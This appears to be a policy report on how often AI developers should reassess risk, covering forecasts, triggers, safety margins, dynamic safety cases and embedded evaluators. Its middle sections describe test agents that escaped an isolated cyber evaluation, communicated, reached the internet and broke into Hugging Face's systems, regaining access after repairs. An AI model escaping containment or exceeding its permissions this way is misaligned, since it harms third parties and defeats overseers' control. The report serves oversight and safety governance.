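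Other forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Progress on METR's 80 per cent time horizon was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central path from the forecasters' model, or 0.66 times when compared with the graph they first published, which contained an error.

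The project scored its own predictions, and other ways of averaging them give 75 or 84 per cent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that its overall timeline was similar to the lead author's median when they began writing, but that they accepted a lower chance of being right to make it more detailed. The scenario therefore tests their views on pace more fairly than their views on particular events.

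A forecast can also look wrong at first and more accurate later. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. When the project graded the scenario early that year, it counted this measure as behind pace. In November 2026, METR's central estimate of the speedup in AI research at Anthropic was also about 1.9. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and METR's covers only one company, but a developer that had dismissed the forecast after a year would probably have done so too soon.

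Forecasters can overestimate some kinds of AI progress while underestimating others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the AI Digest survey for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81 per cent, but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Individual predictions can be even less accurate. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that gave a 60 per cent chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025, but no such model did.

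Asking one trusted expert for a range doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this disagreement accounted for roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts, and their uncertainty about their own answers for the other half. On the programming question, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030, while the median expert expected 33 per cent. Larkfield would need to combine several people's ranges, and the result would be wide.

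### What a wide range requires

Suppose Larkfield's best model has a time horizon of 20 hours at the as-of date. Fifteen months later, just before the next yearly report, the horizon would be about 88 hours (a little over two 40-hour weeks of skilled work) if it doubled every seven months, and about 270 hours (nearly seven weeks) if it doubled every four.

Larkfield could prepare safeguards for the top of the range. That would be cautious but expensive, because on the slower path it wouldn't have a model that needed them for another 11 months. In the meantime it would pay for extra security and monitoring, and its customers might put up with unnecessarily strict filters. Competitive pressure would make this hard to sustain, especially if the previous year's high forecast had proved wrong.

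Larkfield could instead prepare for the middle of the range and state the capability level above which its conclusions no longer hold. This is cheaper and probably more realistic. But someone has to test each new model against that level, and any model that exceeds it needs a new assessment, even if the yearly one isn't due. The forward-looking assessment is still useful because much of the planning is already done, but it can't replace the tests.

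Even well-judged ranges will sometimes be exceeded. If Larkfield sets ranges for ten dangerous abilities, each with a 5 per cent chance that the true value is above the top, and the errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one ability will exceed its range. An insurer can use the same capital to cover different kinds of loss, but a safeguard prepared for one ability may not help with another.

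### The parts of a company that change slowly

A developer's assessment also covers governance, security programmes, staffing, incentives and risk appetite (how much risk the board is willing to accept). These usually change more slowly than models. Larkfield may release eight models in a year under the same board, with the same bonus scheme and much the same security team. Reviewing all of that before each release would take time away from testing the model.

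Anthropic's record supports this only in part. Anthropic published the second version of its safety policy nearly 13 months after the first, but in 2026 it revised version 3 several times within months. On 2 April, just over five weeks after version 3 took effect, it updated its list of safety goals because it had already met two of them. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers, which changed who controls the process. An account of Anthropic's governance written in February would have been wrong in places by May.

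Governance changes are easier to keep up with than changes in capability, because the company makes them deliberately. Anthropic knew the day the Trust gained its new power and could correct the relevant page immediately, as euro-area banks do when they revise part of their ICAAP.

A full review of the company is still necessary, because some risks build up across models and don't appear in any one model's report. Suppose Larkfield has a team that can examine 1,000 safety alerts a day, and each of its five models produces 300 a day. Larkfield can truthfully state in each model's report that the team has more than three times the capacity that model needs. But together the models produce 1,500 alerts a day, so a third of them go unexamined. A rule that prompts an assessment of one model at a time won't necessarily make anyone add up the demands on the team.

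This is a strong argument for reviewing the whole company periodically, but not for doing so every 12 months. If a developer releases 12 models a year, a yearly review must cover the combined effects of all 12, while a half-yearly review must cover those of about six. The best interval depends on how quickly the company adds models, users and shared systems.

### Do shorter cycles produce worse reports?

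More frequent assessments could be less thorough, with staff copying the previous report and changing the date. Reports by US listed companies offer some evidence, although they are disclosures for investors and not self-assessments. A company lists its main risks in its annual report and must update the list in a quarterly report if there have been material changes.

In *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, Kingsley and Jaconi (2026) examined the first quarterly reports that 427 large companies filed after 2 April 2025, when the US government announced sweeping tariffs. Only 94, or 22 per cent, updated their risk disclosures. Among the other 333, about two-thirds stated that nothing material had changed, and about a fifth referred readers to earlier reports without saying so. Some companies were no doubt unaffected or had already covered tariffs in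 their annual reports, but the result fits the worry that frequent updates can become a formality, even in an eventful quarter.

Yearly reports have the same problem, so a longer interval evidently doesn't guarantee fresh thinking. Kingsley and Jaconi found that more than half of the companies had used the same number of headings in their annual risk section for five years in a row. The section also grew longer at most companies in the latest year, to an average of about 14 pages.

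The quarterly updates that companies did make were informative. Filzen (2015), in *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, found that companies that updated their risk disclosures had lower share returns around the filing date than those that didn't, and were more likely to have very bad earnings surprises later. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that investors and analysts didn't react fully to these updates at first, mainly when an update was important but vague about how the risk would affect the business. A short report can therefore be useful if it is specific about what has changed.

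Bank supervision provides some evidence that more frequent assessments can add little. Large US banks used to run an extra stress test in the middle of each yearly cycle. After Congress changed the law, the Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) abolished this test because it had brought only modest risk-management benefits and given the market little new information. Some respondents wanted to keep the test until it had been through a full business cycle. The Federal Reserve went ahead but kept the power to require more frequent tests.

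The extra test added little partly because a large bank's loans usually don't change much in six months. If AI models' time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in that time, so a second assessment at a frontier developer is less likely to repeat the first.

Frequent testing also leaves less time to improve the tests, which is partly why Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six. Testing too often can even make the latest results older. Yates and colleagues describe systems in which a source sends updates faster than the network can deliver them, so each update waits behind earlier ones. If Larkfield's team needed two months for a full assessment but a new one came due every month, and the team completed them in order, the twelfth report would appear 13 months after its as-of date. In practice, the team would start doing less thorough assessments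 long before then.

These costs are a reason to avoid full assessments every month, but not to leave everything for a year. A developer can run a small set of tests often, report only the changes, and still do a full assessment once or twice a year. Readers would have to combine the updates with the last full report, but that is less of a nuisance than relying on year-old figures.

### Which parts can wait a year

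A developer could update each part of its assessment on a schedule that matches how quickly that part goes out of date. The largest US banks do something similar under the Federal Reserve's 2019 rule, testing monthly whether they could survive a loss of funding and running their own capital stress tests yearly.

The error in an old measurement also grows differently depending on what was measured. Yates and colleagues note that the error in estimating a system's state from an old reading eventually levels off if the system is stable, but grows exponentially if it is unstable. If Larkfield's security team varies between 90 and 110 people, an old headcount will never be very wrong, but an old capability score can become more wrong every month. An assessment of a filter may be accurate until the day somebody publishes a way around the filter.

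| Part of the assessment | What puts it out of date | How quickly | Is yearly enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities, incentives and risk appetite | Reorganisation, new owners, a stock market listing | Usually over a year or more, with occasional jumps | Yes, if the company corrects it after a known change |
| Security programme and staffing | Departures, new methods of attack, more models to protect | Over several months | For the overall plan, but not for weaknesses or workload |
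| List of possible threats | New abilities, research findings, incidents | Slowly, then suddenly | For a full review, with additions in between |
| Combined risk across models | New models and users, shared safeguards | Over several months | Only if the company adds few models |
| Forecasts of capability | Each new test result | Within a few months | No |
| Abilities of the strongest models | Training, new tools, better testing methods | Within weeks or months | No |
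| Strength of filters and monitoring | New ways round them, changes to settings | Sometimes within a day | No |
| Tools, permissions and access | Product updates, decisions about customers | Within days or weeks | No |

The speeds in the table are judgements, not measurements, and will differ between companies. A developer that releases one model a year and seldom changes its tools could leave more until the yearly review. A developer that uses AI to automate much of its research may have to review even its staffing more often, because a team large enough to check the work of 100 engineers may be too small to check the output of thousands of agents.

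A board can therefore use a yearly assessment to check whether the right people are responsible for each risk, whether their incentives encourage them to report bad news, and whether the long-term security plan is adequate. It can't rely on the assessment to decide whether to release a new model or to determine whether last spring's filters still work. When Larkfield decided to let Heron run unsupervised for five days, it could have learned from a sound January assessment who had to approve the change and how much risk the board would accept, but not how Heron would behave on the fifth day.

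## Which events should trigger a new assessment of AI risk?

The most useful triggers are the start of a model's internal use and the first sign of a failed safeguard, because both can come while there is still time to prevent harm. Waiting until release can be too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. But staff can easily misread early warnings, so a developer also needs to set a maximum interval between assessments.

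*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends a similar combination. Participants didn't agree on how often developers should update their risk models, but most thought developers should update them when the evidence changes substantively, not only on a fixed schedule.

### Eight possible triggers

| Trigger | Who can observe it | When it comes | How a developer can miss or game it |
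|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | The developer's planners | Often months before the model is ready | Leaving out gains from new tools or longer reasoning |
| Start of internal use | The developer's staff | Weeks or months before release | Calling the use an experiment |
| Jump on set evaluations | The developer and any outside testers | When somebody runs the tests | Testing late, or with tests that are too easy |
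| New tools or autonomy | Product teams, then customers | Before the change, if the developer planned it | Adding them in small steps |
| Safeguard failure | Security staff, users, outside researchers | Often before serious harm | Failing to connect separate signs |
| Incident | The developer, victims, sometimes the public | After harm or a near miss | Defining incidents narrowly |
| Public release | Everybody | After internal use has begun | Calling the release experimental |
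| A rival's release | Everybody | At a time the developer can't control | Citing it as a reason to loosen safeguards |

Several developers have dropped compute as a trigger, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends combining it with a fixed time interval. It gave one developer no marks for evaluation frequency because that developer promised tests on an "ongoing basis" without specifying an interval or an amount of growth in compute. Compute is probably most useful for scheduling tests.

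Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public criticism often leads companies to fix problems in released products, but the public can't criticize systems it doesn't know about. The start of internal use can also be hard to date if a model spreads gradually from ten engineers to a thousand. A developer could avoid most disputes by treating the first test in which a model can act on the company's systems as the start of internal use.

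A jump in evaluation scores is the most direct sign that a model has become more dangerous, but its reliability depends on the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

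For tools and other modifications, the trigger should depend on what the model can now do, not how the developer changed it. Adapting a model through prompts may have the same effect as further training, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might choose prompts so that it can argue it has not substantially modified the model.

A developer learns little about its own model from a rival's release, but the release can show that a dangerous ability is possible and worth testing for. A rival's incident is more informative. For example, Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

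### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI's safety framework distinguishes High from Critical cyber ability. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. The table combines OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with its later announcements. Axios reported the 27 June alert in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

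| Date | What happened | Possible trigger | Days from the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI launches its first model treated as High in cyber | Release, capability | 156 before |
| May and June | It begins training research models not meant for release | Internal use, if this includes training | Up to 10 weeks before |
| Late May | A team sees agents reach the internet without permission | Safeguard failure | About 6 weeks before |
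| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the test | Safeguard failure | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and later resumes testing | Incident | 6 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | – | – |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, which it links to the break-in the next day | Incident | 8 after |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra is Critical | Capability | 27 after |
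| 1 September | It names Astra as Critical | Capability | 52 after |
| 3 September | It begins to roll out Astra | Release | 54 after |

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity exercises without internet access, and OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents found ways to communicate and get online, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to pass the test.

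An assessment triggered by Astra's release would have come almost eight weeks too late to prevent this, and Astra was not involved. A release trigger would not have applied to the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part, but assessing it as a product would not necessarily have covered tests with reduced safeguards.

A compute trigger probably wouldn't have helped either, since OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Relying on a jump in evaluation results is also risky. The agents broke out during a cyber evaluation, so the test that could have revealed the danger also gave them an opportunity to cause harm. A developer should therefore check that its test environment can contain a model before testing it for dangerous abilities.

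A trigger based on internal use would have applied in May or June if it covered training and testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, covers externally deployed models and "in some cases" internal ones, for risks from circumventing oversight. The July incident fits that description fairly well, but under this wording OpenAI decides which cases count.

A safeguard failure is the best candidate for a trigger. The tests relied on agents being unable to reach the internet, and by late May a team at OpenAI had seen that some could. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever a model escapes its test environment would have applied about six weeks before the break-in.

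### What hindsight adds

Axios quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The timeline lists the signals that preceded the break-in but not similar ones that no break-in followed, so it can't show how many false alarms a rule based on such signals would have caused. The leaders who responded in July also didn't know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, and a trigger can't work if the warning doesn't reach the people who apply it.

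OpenAI found the rise in bad behaviour by re-examining old training records with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. Staff did not have these monitors in June, and the original ones might have missed the rise. The evidence on the early warnings also comes mainly from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

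An earlier assessment might not have prevented the break-in either. After 5 July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents were online again by another route. OpenAI had repaired the service without recognising that containment had failed more widely. A new assessment would have helped only if somebody had asked what else depended on the agents being isolated.

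The capability trigger worked better in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of internal evaluations, along with expert assessments. It then paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Critical rating was not confirmed until September, so acting on "cannot rule out" gained 25 days over waiting for proof. This is not a clean test of the trigger, because the July incident had already made OpenAI more careful. But OpenAI's first High launch was only six months earlier, so a yearly assessment done in February would not have been due again for another six months.

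### A maximum interval with short updates

A developer can set a maximum interval between assessments, such as six months, and start a new one earlier when a trigger applies. Only a full assessment should restart the interval, because otherwise the developer could put off full assessments indefinitely by publishing short updates.

The workshop report suggests keeping updates short by recording the assumptions behind the developer's risk estimates, along with the evidence for each assumption and the developer's confidence in it. When something changes, the developer can look up which assumptions are now in doubt. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar approach for robots, in which a minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to a robot's core behaviour or physical authority may require a new evaluation of the whole system. If Larkfield lets Heron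 send files to other apps, it should recheck its claims about data theft but can probably leave those about biological weapons alone.

Developers should compare each updated model with the version that last had a full assessment, rather than with the previous update, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

### Safety margins

An assessment that holds only up to a stated capability level needs a safety margin, so the developer sets an alert level low enough that, at the expected rate of progress, no model will reach the dangerous level before the next assessment. If capability doubles every *d* months and the next assessment is *t* months away, the alert level is the dangerous level divided by 2^(t/d).

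Suppose Larkfield decides that it would need much stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 160 hours, and horizons double every four months. The alert level would then be about 95 hours with three months between assessments, 57 with six, and 20 with twelve. A long interval therefore requires an alert level so low that many harmless models would exceed it.

The margin also depends on the forecast doubling time. If horizons actually double every three months, a model just below the 57-hour alert level could have a successor at 160 hours after four and a half months, six weeks before the next assessment. Larkfield should therefore use a shorter doubling time than its best guess.

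Google DeepMind uses margins of this kind, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will stay below the critical level. The reviewers object that developers work to increase some of the relevant abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because these abilities make products more useful. They want the company to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate its conclusion. This would help with sudden gains in ability, for which a margin based on a steady trend may be too small.

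### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a dynamic version that a developer refreshes whenever it changes the system. After each update, the developer has to show that:

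- it followed a formal procedure for making the change and can reverse it;
- the new version is not significantly worse on safety tests than the previous one or another reference system;
- a set of live safety indicators has stayed within limits that it declared in advance.

A breached limit casts doubt on a specific part of the argument. For example, if Larkfield's case assumes that a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and weekly tests show that it stops 97 per cent, Larkfield knows to reconsider the conclusion that relies on that assumption.

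Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline. If ten updates each lower the filter's success rate by 0.3 percentage points, each drop may be too small to be statistically significant. But together they lower the rate from 99 to 96 per cent, so four times as many dangerous requests get through. The limits declared in advance would catch this only if Larkfield didn't relax them.

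Live indicators also have limits. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically show whether a system has violated a constraint, not how likely it is to fail. These monitors cover only the activity that a developer connects to them. Before the July incident, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run that used tools. Lee and colleagues' approach also needs more testing, since their case study, a system for evaluating government tenders, uses a different pattern of argument.

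### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get some future changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker then doesn't need to file a new submission for each change in the plan (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

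The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that an unplanned change requires a new assessment if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, while changes the provider specified in the initial assessment are treated differently.

Larkfield could have used such a plan for Heron's longer runs. In June 2028 it would have listed the increase from eight hours to five days, the tests Heron had to pass first, and the results that would rule out the increase. In September it would have needed only to run those tests. The plan would have saved time and made it harder to lower the standard just before a launch.

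The method suits planned changes to tools and access better than new models, whose abilities a developer often discovers only after training. A medical device also has a defined purpose, whereas customers use a general model for almost anything. And the FDA reviews the device maker's plan. If Larkfield approved its own plan, it could include changes that it hadn't properly assessed.

### Evaluators inside the company

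Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that such evaluators examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well the models' behaviour matches the developer's intentions. Outsiders find these hard to judge without access to internal systems. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have seen the warnings in May and June and might have asked for a new assessment.

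By October, the companies had made some progress but hadn't settled the main terms. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already has a business partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

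Control over publication was also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve full reports but redacts confidential information.

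OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an embedded evaluator will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

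The most useful power for an evaluator to have over timing would be the right to demand a new assessment, or at least to make public that the company refused one. With access alone, an evaluator could notice a triggering event but could not act on it.

### Too many alarms, too little time

A trigger for every possible safeguard failure could produce more alarms than anyone can investigate. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI now filters them in stages. Simple detectors run constantly and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated checks. Only likely violations of a critical security boundary produce a highest-priority alert. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing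 cost of the activity it covers.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In June, staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the same alert had received the highest priority, they would have had to show that it was false to continue. But most alarms shouldn't lead to a full assessment. A pause and a repair will often be enough, unless the alarm shows that an assumption in the last assessment was wrong.

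Triggers can also lead to rushed work. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of their review. Six people working full time would need about three weeks for that, even if they divided the work perfectly, which is about half of the roughly six weeks between Anthropic's releases of models in its top tiers. When a developer controls the change, it is better to delay it, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development, than to set a short deadline for the assessment. But delay is expensive, so the developer has a reason to decide that no trigger has applied.

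A developer that decides whether its own triggers have been met can also change the response they require. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to safety frameworks, records that one company changed its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The company disclosed the change, but its framework no longer ruled out release at that level of risk.

A simple safeguard is to log every trigger that staff considered and rejected, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. An embedded evaluator or yearly auditor could then check the decisions. If OpenAI had kept such a log, the person who opened the July incident could have read about the signs from May and June in one place.

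### One year under three rules

In a simplified version of 2029, Larkfield completes a full assessment on 1 January. Four things change during the year:

- on 1 February, its engineers start using a new model, Kestrel;
- on 1 April, Kestrel goes on sale;
- on 1 June, customers can let Kestrel operate their desktops;
- on 10 July, users find a way round one of its filters, which staff dismiss as a minor bug.

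Under a yearly rule, Larkfield does its next assessment on 1 January 2030. Under a trigger-only rule, it does a full assessment for every significant change it recognises. Under a combined rule, it does a full assessment for a new model, a short update for other significant changes, and another full assessment no more than six months after the last one.

We assume that Larkfield completes triggered assessments before making planned changes, and that a full assessment finds everything Larkfield missed earlier. The table shows the number of assessments after the first, up to and including 1 January 2030, and the longest time a change was in effect without an assessment that covered it.

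| Rule | Assessments if Larkfield misses only the filter problem | Longest unassessed period | Assessments if it misses every trigger | Longest unassessed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 full | 334 days | 1 full | 334 days |
| Trigger-only | 3 full | 175 days, and continuing | None | 334 days, and continuing |
| Combined | 2 full, 2 short | 22 days | 2 full | 175 days |

If Larkfield had recognised the filter problem too, both rules with triggers would have covered all four changes promptly. The combined rule does better when people miss such problems. It also requires less work here than the trigger-only rule if a short update takes less than half the work of a full assessment.

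The wait was only 22 days partly by luck, because the next full assessment was due on 1 August. If users had found the problem on 2 August, it could have gone unassessed for 183 days. Larkfield could reduce that to about three months by halving the maximum interval between full assessments, but it would have to do more of them.

Larkfield also has only one new model in this example. If it had eight in a year, the combined rule would require at least eight full assessments. It could reduce that number with a safety margin, doing a short update for models that stay below the alert level and a full assessment for those that exceed it.
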